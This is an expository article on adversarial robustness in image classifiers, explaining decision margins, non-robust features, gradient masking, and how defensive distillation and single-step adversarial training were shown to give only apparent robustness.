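# Genuine and Apparent Adversarial Robustness: Moving the Decision Boundary or Hiding the Weakness

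## Decision margins, non-robust features and two meanings of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Interest in the subject took off in the early 2010s, when researchers discovered that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could switch an image-recognition network from a correct answer to a confident wrong one. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report that such examples exist close to virtually every input of a standard network. Researchers have proposed many defences, but a lot of them turned out not to work.

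A defence can score well in two ways. It can change the classifier so that small alterations to the input no longer change the answer, or it can leave the classifier as fragile as before but make the damaging alterations hard to find with existing attacks. Both produce the same kind of number in a results table when the defence is first published, so we need some geometry to tell them apart.

### Classifiers, attacks and threat models

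A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the returned label changes. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability. To find which way to adjust the weights, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight.

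An attacker can turn this machinery around. With the weights fixed, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the *input* show, pixel by pixel, which small changes would raise the loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made a one-line attack out of this input gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

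Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger but slower variant that takes many small gradient steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

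Researchers define the "allowed region" with a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A threat model specifies the norm, the radius ε and what the attacker knows. For small colour images, a common choice is 8/255 in the maximum norm, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs or works on a substitute. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. These norms don't capture every change a person would call small. Rotating a picture slightly, for example, changes many pixel values by a large amount.

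### Robust accuracy and mean margin

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues set out two measures of robustness. Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier still gives the correct label after the worst perturbation of size at most ε:

P( f(x + r_ε(x)) = y )

Here r_ε(x) is the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. The other measure starts from the margin of an input, the size of the smallest perturbation r*(x) that changes its label, and averages over the data:

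E[ ‖r*(x)‖ ]

Only the mean margin is independent of the attacker's strength. Suppose a network classifies every image correctly with a margin of 0.02. Its robust accuracy is 100% against an attacker with a budget of 0.01 and zero against one with a budget of 0.03. The mean margin is 0.02 in both cases, because its formula contains no ε. It still depends on the norm, and measuring it on a real network requires an attack, which causes the problems discussed later.

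Robust accuracy and mean margin both summarise the distribution of margins across the data. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and whose margin exceeds ε. Plotted against ε, it starts at ordinary accuracy and falls, and the area under the curve equals the mean margin if misclassified inputs count as zero. One point on the curve gives little information about the rest. If half the images have a margin of 0.02 and the other half 0.04, robust accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031) is 50%. It would still be 50% if the larger margins were 0.4.

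A large margin is useless without accuracy. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has no decision boundary, so its margin is infinite. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by treating error under attack as the sum of ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error counts the inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of the boundary. A defence should reduce boundary error without an equal rise in ordinary error.

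### A linear example

For a linear classifier, we can calculate all of these quantities by hand. Suppose the classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. One input has one strong feature, with value 1 and weight 1, and 100 weak features, each with value 0.1 and weight 0.2. Its score is 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 3.

An attacker who may change every feature by up to ε lowers the score most by moving each one against its weight. The weights sum to 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21, so the score falls by 21ε. It starts at 3 and reaches zero when ε = 3/21, or about 0.14, which is the margin in the maximum norm. At that point the strong feature has only fallen from 1 to 0.86, but the weak features have fallen from 0.1 to −0.04, so all hundred of them now count toward the wrong answer.

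Dropping the weak features lowers both the score and the sum of the weights to 1, which puts the boundary at a distance of 1. The classifier is less confident, but its margin is seven times as large. It will also be less accurate if the weak features carried information that the strong one lacks.

Adding 0.14 to some features and subtracting it from others at random typically moves the score by about 0.32, a tenth of what it would take to change the answer. This is why a classifier can withstand heavy random noise but fail under a tiny chosen perturbation. The margin also depends on the norm. In Euclidean distance, the boundary lies at the score divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 3/√5 = 1.34 with the weak features and 1 without them. So removing the weak features multiplies the margin by seven against an attacker limited in how much it can change each feature,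 but cuts it by a quarter against one limited in Euclidean distance. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it names the norm.

The arithmetic comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. In general, with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the attacker shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays small. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on attacked ones at ε = 0.25.

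They also blamed the vulnerability of deep networks on this linearity, but the evidence supports this claim less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measures how networks behave along straight lines through the input space and reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe networks as roughly linear around a typical input, apart from a few strongly curved directions, which tend to be the ones that attacks exploit. The linear picture explains why a single gradient step so often succeeds, but it does not describe a deep network closely, and there is no reason to expect that making a network less linear would be enough to make it robust.

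### Non-robust features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) first worked out what would follow if real data contained weak features like those hundred. In their model, one feature agrees with the label with probability p, say 95%. A further d features are almost pure noise, each with variance 1 and a mean of only η in the direction of the label. Their average, however, classifies more than 99% of inputs correctly once η reaches 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can give each weak feature the mean it would have under the opposite label, reducing the average's accuracy to below 1%.

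It follows that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ on these data has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p) against that attacker. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attacker. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard kind of linear classifier, ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. Adversarial training leads to the robust one by training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is a property of the distribution.

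Researchers have not settled how general the conflict between robustness and accuracy is. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) derives that, for losses linear in the features, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features. But in the linear model of Tanner and colleagues, a defence can protect some directions in the data without reducing accuracy, so a loss of accuracy is not by itself a sign that a defence is genuine.

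Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, took the idea to images. A feature, in their definition, is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 or −1, the feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

that is, if it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ of each input:

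E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful in the first sense but not robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker within the threat model can reverse that correlation. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the threat model. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because the loss depends only on how features correlate with the label.

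Their first experiment tried to filter the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For every training image x, they altered another, randomly chosen image over 1,000 gradient steps until an adversarially trained network represented it internally in nearly the same way as x. They gave the altered image the label of x. The new set should carry only the features that the robust network used. They made a control set in the same way from an ordinary network, trained new classifiers on each set with ordinary training, and tested them on the original test images using PGD attacks in the Euclidean norm.

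| Training images and method | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, radius 0.25 | Under attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| "Non-robust" images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a partly robust classifier, much less robust than the adversarially trained one but much more robust than the control. The vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the data and not only from the training method.

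In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class t, and used PGD to perturb the image by at most 0.5 in the Euclidean norm until an ordinary network classified it as t. They then relabelled the image as t. The perturbations are nearly invisible, so to a person the new training set looks mislabelled, with frogs labelled "truck" and ships labelled "deer". They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled images. With random target classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced, nine-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

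In a harder variant, the target was always a fixed function of the true class. A classifier that learnt the visible content of those images would systematically mislabel the test set, but the trained classifiers scored 43.7% and 64.4% on it. The faint patterns that PGD adds evidently contain real information about the classes. These patterns also explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another, since both networks have learnt them from the same data.

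Researchers soon raised objections. Gabriel Goh showed that a small part of the random-target result could come from robust features that leak into the perturbations. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. A new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and claimed only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of the vulnerability.

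Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that if non-robust patterns are real features of the images, they should also be useful to other ways of learning. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets with ordinary supervised learning and with three methods that need no labels (contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models). They then measured how accurate a linear classifier was when it used what each network had learnt, relative to training on the original images. The score for each set was the lowest result among the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. They concluded that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

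They also attacked the classifiers trained on the "robust" set with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that is a standard measure of robust accuracy. In the Euclidean norm at radius 0.5, about 19% accuracy remained, close to the 21.85% in the table, so the original figure roughly holds in its own threat model. In the maximum norm at 4/255, accuracy was 12.37%, and networks that had learnt from the same sort of images without labels did even worse.

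The most recent paper in the dispute, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), partly supports each side. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, so that result is solid. They then sorted adversarial examples by whether the perturbation also shifts the output of four further networks, trained identically from different random starting weights. If it does, it presumably manipulates a feature of the data. If it hardly does, they call the example an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to one set of weights. Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% counted as bugs under their loosest cut-off at a radius of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, so bugs matter mostly at small radii. The sorting assumes that networks with different starting weights end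 up with similar boundaries, and they expect a continuum rather than a clean division.

Training on the "robust" images moved the decision boundary, but not far. Crawford and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of size 3/255, against 3.7% for an ordinary classifier. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Li and colleagues had taken this kind of gap as a sign that robust features are not enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because most of the successful attacks at 8/255 worked through non-robust features, which the new classifier had relearned from images that were supposed to lack them. They attribute the failure to the attempt to capture robust features in a dataset.

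The remaining disagreement is largely about what "useful" means. The classifiers that attackers face are supervised, and for supervised classifiers non-robust features do predict the label. A network that keeps relying on these features has a decision boundary close to its data, whatever else a defender adds to it.

### Robustness that is only apparent

Dropping the weak features moved the boundary in the linear example. A defender could instead keep all 101 features and pass the score through one more function, tanh(100 × score). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign, so the classifier gives the same answer as before on every input and the boundary does not move. But at a score of 3 the output is tanh(300), which differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁶⁰. A computer rounds that to 1 and computes the slope as zero.

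FGSM now multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the original input. PGD takes a hundred steps of length zero. The input is still classified correctly under either attack at a radius of 0.15, so the defender could report it as robust. An attacker who removes the tanh and computes the gradient of the plain score gets the original weights back. Moving every feature by 0.15 then lowers the score to 3 − 0.15 × 21 = −0.15, which changes the prediction.

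| Classifier | Score | Gradient that the attacker computes | Margin, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 features | 3 | the weights, 1 and 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Strong feature only | 1 | the weight, 1 | 1 |
| All 101 features, then tanh | about 1 | 0 | 0.14 |

This is called gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. When the design of the defence causes the masking, as with the tanh, it is usually called obfuscated gradients.

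Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also draw the general distinction geometrically. They write that "true" robustness necessarily implies a large distance between the data and the decision boundary, so a defence must change the classifier's geometry to achieve it. In their account, a "false" sense of robustness arises when a defence protects the model from one specific attack, or when it "hides" the non-robust features without making the model robust. The tanh classifier closely fits the last description, since it still depends on all hundred weak features and only hides them from the gradient.

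Masking does not require anybody to intend it. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared a range of CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, among them one whose training was ordinary except for a cap on the size of the gradients that update the weights. That network kept 54.0% accuracy under FGSM. Under PGD it kept 11.5%, and under AutoAttack none. A network adversarially trained with PGD at the same radius scored lower under FGSM, at 35.0%, and then hardly fell: 29.5% under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack. Anyone with only the FGSM column would have picked the wrong network. (The percentages come in steps of half a point, so the test sample was probably a few hundred images, but differences of this size do not need a large one.)

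Gomes also argues that masking comes in degrees, and his figures support this. A published defence called Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack, while an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero under both. The defence may well have moved the boundary for some inputs and masked the gradient for others, so neither "real" nor "fake" would fully describe its robustness.

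### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

All of these percentages come from attacks, which can only give upper limits on robustness. An adversarial example at distance r from an input proves that the margin there is at most r. Similarly, accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed. Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is intractable for deep networks in general, so attacks only approximate it. Running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail can lower the limit on robust accuracy.

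A failed attack proves nothing about the margin. PGD fails on the tanh classifier at 0.15, where an adversarial example exists, and also on the classifier that uses only the strong feature, where none exists. As Gomes describes, this leaves an evaluator unsure whether a network masks its gradients, because the right attack may not have been found yet. Diagnostic tests can raise or lower the suspicion of masking.

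Lower limits on the margin come from certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction. A certificate covers every attack inside the threat model, including attacks not yet invented. For the linear classifier, a perturbation that changes no feature by more than r cannot shift the score by more than 21r, so the prediction cannot change when r is below 3/21. The attack from earlier reaches the boundary at exactly 3/21, so the upper and lower limits are equal and this is the margin. Adding the tanh changes neither limit, because the proof does not use gradients.

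For deep networks, the upper and lower limits on robust accuracy seldom meet. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that verification takes a lot of computation in high dimensions and that the methods of their time mostly suited particular types of classifier. They also discuss randomized smoothing, a defence that averages the classifier's decisions over randomly perturbed copies of the input and comes with a certificate. If attacks cause errors on 40% of the test inputs and certificates cover 45%, all of them correct predictions, then robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. The other 15% of inputs are undecided because the attacks failed on them and no certificate covers them, and neither fact is evidence of whether the classifier is robust there.

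## Defensive distillation: a defence that flattened the gradient

One of the best-known early defences for deep networks worked in nearly the same way as the toy tanh classifier, although its inventors had a different aim. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a training procedure called defensive distillation. They reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Less than a year later, a different attack against the defence succeeded on every image.

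### How the defence worked

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had developed distillation to compress large networks into small ones. It relies on the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns the scores for the labels into probabilities. These scores are the logits, z. With a setting T, the temperature, the probability of label i is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Networks normally use T = 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. If two logits differ by 5, the softmax gives 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51% and 49% at T = 100.

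Defensive distillation keeps the second network the same size as the first and has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These become the "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
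4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting individual training images too tightly, making it smoother around them. They also derived that, for fixed logits, the sensitivity of the output to the input is inversely proportional to T. They thought the sensitivity would stay low when T was set back to 1 because that step does not change the weights, though they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

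They tested the defence with their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It ranks pixels by how much they help a chosen wrong class, changes the highest-ranked ones, and stops after 112 pixels. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. At temperature T = 100, the attack's success rate fell to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images never dropped by more than 1.37%.

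They also found that the gradients had almost disappeared. On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother model.

Their paper defined robustness as the mean margin, which is the right quantity, but they measured it with the same attack. On MNIST, the average share of pixels the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 13.79% is about 108 pixels, just short of the 112 at which the attack stops. The figure probably reflects that limit more than the position of the boundary.

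Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race. In their view, existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model, and it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

### Why the gradient vanished

The derivation holds the logits fixed, but training adjusts them. Suppose an ordinary two-class network separates the right class from the wrong one by a logit gap of 5. A network trained at T = 100 divides its logits by 100 before the softmax, so it needs a gap of 500 to produce the same probabilities. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

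When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax receives the full gap of 500. The wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

This wipes out the gradient. With two classes and a logit gap of g, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and its derivative with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = −p_wrong · ∇ₓg

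An attacker needs the second factor, ∇ₓg, to know which pixels to change. It is as large as before, but the computer multiplies it by zero. Researchers later classed this as a vanishing gradient, one of three types of obfuscated gradients.

Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax brings p_wrong back to 0.7% and makes the gradient usable again. It doesn't move the boundary, where g = 0, because g/100 is zero at the same inputs. The distilled network closely resembles the tanh classifier, since for two classes the softmax probability of the right answer is (1 + tanh(g/2))/2. The large multiplier comes from training in distillation, whereas the designer of the toy example set it by hand.

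### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, first repaired the attack that Papernot's team had used. The team had run it on the softmax probabilities, where the gradient was zero. An older version used the logits, which avoided that problem, but it failed because it treated every change in a logit as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised another class's logit by 15, even when that other class had no chance of becoming the answer. Larger logits made such mistakes more common.

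Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. The repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on a distilled MNIST network and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the digits harder to attack.

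Their second paper went further and built new attacks from scratch. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner searched for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

Here t is the attacker's target class, and c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit. Because f uses only logits, the way the softmax squeezes them afterwards does not affect the attack.

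They chose this f after comparing seven candidates on an ordinary MNIST network. Both functions built on logits succeeded every time, while three of those built on probabilities found adversarial examples for only 44% to 55% of random targets. The usual cross-entropy loss always succeeded but needed perturbations about a quarter larger than f did. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original images and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. So the loss an attacker computes from softmax outputs is already nearly flat around the data in ordinary networks, and distillation made it much flatter.

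On distilled networks, the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images in all three norms they tried. The third, besides the Euclidean and maximum norms, is the number of pixels changed. The mean perturbations for a randomly chosen target class are the most direct evidence about the margin:

| Measure of perturbation | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | MNIST | 16 | 19 |
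| Pixels changed | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean norm | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Euclidean norm | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Maximum norm | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Maximum norm | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This seems right for MNIST, where the perturbations grew by between an eighth and a quarter, although the original measurement had suggested a ninefold margin. It is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the Euclidean and maximum-norm perturbations nearly doubled, and the mean Euclidean distance to the easiest of the nine wrong classes rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the maximum-norm perturbation was still only 0.023, or about 6 of 255 brightness steps, which is less than the common budget of 8. All these figures are upper limits, because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations, and they come from one network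 of each kind.

If distillation had moved the boundary, higher temperatures should presumably have moved it further. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, just as Papernot's team had reported. With the new Euclidean attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05. Carlini and Wagner did not report the same test for CIFAR-10, so the cause of the larger distances there remains unclear.

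*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped FGSM. Zero gradients would explain that, but Carlini and Wagner noted that the defence still held when the attacker divided the logits by T, and they could not say why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later claimed that simpler attacks than Carlini and Wagner's, including a targeted gradient-sign method, also get past distillation. This is mathematically plausible because, for a loss aimed at class t, the derivative with respect to that class's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when p_t is close to zero. Whether the attacker sees a zero gradient may therefore depend on the choice of loss and on how the software computes it.

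### Substitute models and the term "gradient masking"

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and several of the same colleagues gave separate evidence against distillation, using an attack that does not use the defended network's gradients. They assumed a black-box attacker who sees only the network's labels.

The attacker has the target model label a small set of inputs, for example ten images of each digit, and uses them to train a local network, the substitute. The attacker then shifts each image along the sign of the substitute's derivative for the assigned label, which produces new images in directions where the answer is likely to vary. The attacker has the target label these too, retrains the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeats the cycle. Once the substitute's decision boundary roughly follows the target's, the attacker runs FGSM on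 the substitute and submits the results to the target.

A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made in this way. A model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% and one hosted by Google 88.94% when the attacker used only 800 queries and a logistic-regression substitute. The perturbations were large, at 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but the attacker knew nothing about the models' internals.

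Papernot and colleagues then tested the attack on their own defence, using MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these networks, but it succeeded through a substitute at every temperature. They suggested that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images, while the gradients of the undistilled substitute remain usable. It is hard to explain why the black-box attack succeeded if distillation had moved the boundary far away.

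They introduced the term *gradient masking* for defences like distillation. Their example was to replace a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example and has no gradient to follow. They argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not help if an attacker can find them by other means. A survey from the same year, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), judged that the substitute attack would probably work on any defence of this type.

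Carlini and Wagner got a similar result by raising κ, the setting in their loss that controls how far the target class must lead before the attack stops. Adversarial examples built on one ordinary MNIST network fooled another almost every time once κ reached about 20, but fooling a distilled network every time required κ = 40. Distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) later revised the procedure to combine each training image's original label with an estimate of the first network's uncertainty.

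### Masking from ordinary training choices

Ordinary training methods, without an unusual setting such as a temperature of 100, can also mask gradients. One common method, label smoothing, lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Papernot and colleagues tried this in 2015 as an alternative to distillation, and their attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They also mentioned an independent finding that smoothing partly resists FGSM, and suggested that it might stop attacks that need little computation but not stronger iterative ones.

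Much heavier smoothing can also defeat an iterative attack. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step adversarial examples that started from a large random shift. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 0% without smoothing and about 75% with a smoothing factor of 0.75, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed high.

The numbers look quite different from those in distillation. With a factor of 0.75, the network is trained to give the correct class a probability of 25% and each of the nine others 8.3%. This takes a logit gap of only 1.1, so no probability comes near the rounding limit. Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to the shape of the loss, which becomes smooth close to the training images while adversarial examples remain a little further out. Their derivation shows only that smoothing weakens the gradients used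 in training, so the experiment is better evidence. The masking shrank considerably when they trained on ten-step attacks instead of single-step ones.

Naseer and colleagues built an attack that gets around this by taking guidance from a surrogate, a second network whose gradients work normally. The attack optimises against the defended network, but it steers the search toward the directions the surrogate indicates and rescales the defended network's logits. They argue that simply transferring adversarial examples from the surrogate is less effective because those examples contain noise specific to the surrogate's weights. They report that their attack matches AutoAttack with much less computation and that it significantly lowers the measured robustness of recent defences with heavy label smoothing.

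Differentially private training, which limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example, can have a similar effect. It caps the size of each example's gradient at C and adds random noise before updating the weights. Some researchers had found that, in some settings, private networks resisted attacks better, and concluded that the method could improve both privacy and robustness.

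Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, checked this on MNIST with two architectures. In most settings, PGD at a radius of 0.3 succeeded on every image if it took enough steps. On one architecture, with a high cap (C = 10) and strong noise, its success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. The other architecture, LeNet, showed no plateau at the same settings, and the LeNet network trained without differential privacy was the most robust.

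Boenisch and colleagues also used an attack that needs no gradients. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary toward the original, using only the network's predictions. They concluded that the private networks were no more robust than ordinary ones and that an unfortunate choice of C and noise had masked the gradients. The fragile network that Gomes trained used a similar cap, without the noise.

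Ordinary training can also produce zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in two of the architectures it trained to classify images of paper ballots, SimpleCNN and ResNet-20. The models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and the paper traces the zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, as in distillation. A modified loss based on differences between logits made the attack work again.

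## Single-step adversarial training: robustness to one attack only

Defensive distillation masked its gradients through an unusual temperature setting. Adversarial training seems less prone to this problem because each attack in training targets the network's current weights. But these attacks take a lot of computation. The fastest is a single FGSM step, and a network trained on FGSM examples can become almost immune to FGSM while stronger attacks still succeed on nearly every image.

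### What a single step misses

Ordinary training computes one gradient for each batch of images. FGSM adds a second, with respect to the pixels, which roughly doubles the computation. Ten-step PGD adds ten, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. On a dataset as large as ImageNet, that is a strong reason to prefer FGSM.

Adversarial training is meant to lower the loss at the worst perturbation within the radius, but single-step training lowers it only at the perturbation FGSM produces. The two are the same if the gradient is constant across the allowed region, as in a linear model, but they can be far apart in a deep network. Because FGSM's perturbation depends on the model's weights, training can lower the loss by changing the weights so that FGSM produces a weaker attack.

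Suppose an attacker moves every pixel by t brightness steps along the sign of the gradient at the original image, with a budget of 8. Let s(t) be the logit of the right class minus that of the wrong one in a two-class network, so the answer is right while s is positive. Two networks might have

s(t) = 9 − t and s(t) = 1 − t + t²/8.

Both scores start to fall as t increases from zero, so FGSM takes its full step of 8 in either network and reaches a score of 1, which gives the same loss. The first network's boundary is at t = 9, outside the budget, but the second network gives the wrong answer from about t = 1.2 to t = 6.8. FGSM steps over that range, while PGD with steps of 2 lands in it on its first step, at a score of −0.5.

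### The degenerate minimum

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues argued that single-step training of a sufficiently flexible network has at least two very different optimal solutions. In the first, no perturbation within the radius causes a high loss. In the second, which they called a degenerate minimum, the loss curves so sharply near the data that a single gradient step does not find the damaging perturbations. They compared this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

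They found signs of the degenerate solution in an Inception v3 network that Alexey Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that changes each pixel by up to 16/256 in a step toward the class with the lowest score. Kurakin's team had found that the network withstood single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Because multi-step examples transferred poorly between networks, the team expected the network to hold up against black-box attackers.

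On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues divided the loss from the single-step attack by the loss from an iterative attack. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network, averaging 0.17 against 0.10, so it had not vanished as it does in distillation. But it pointed in a direction that stopped being useful a short distance from the image.

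When Tramèr and colleagues ran the single-step attack directly on the adversarially trained network, it misclassified 26.6% of 10,000 test images. Perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4 were more effective, raising the error rate to 36.3%. A transferred attack that beats the white-box one is a clear sign of masking, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. On the ordinary Inception v3, the white-box attack was much stronger than any transferred one, causing an error rate of 69.6%, compared with at most 43.8%.

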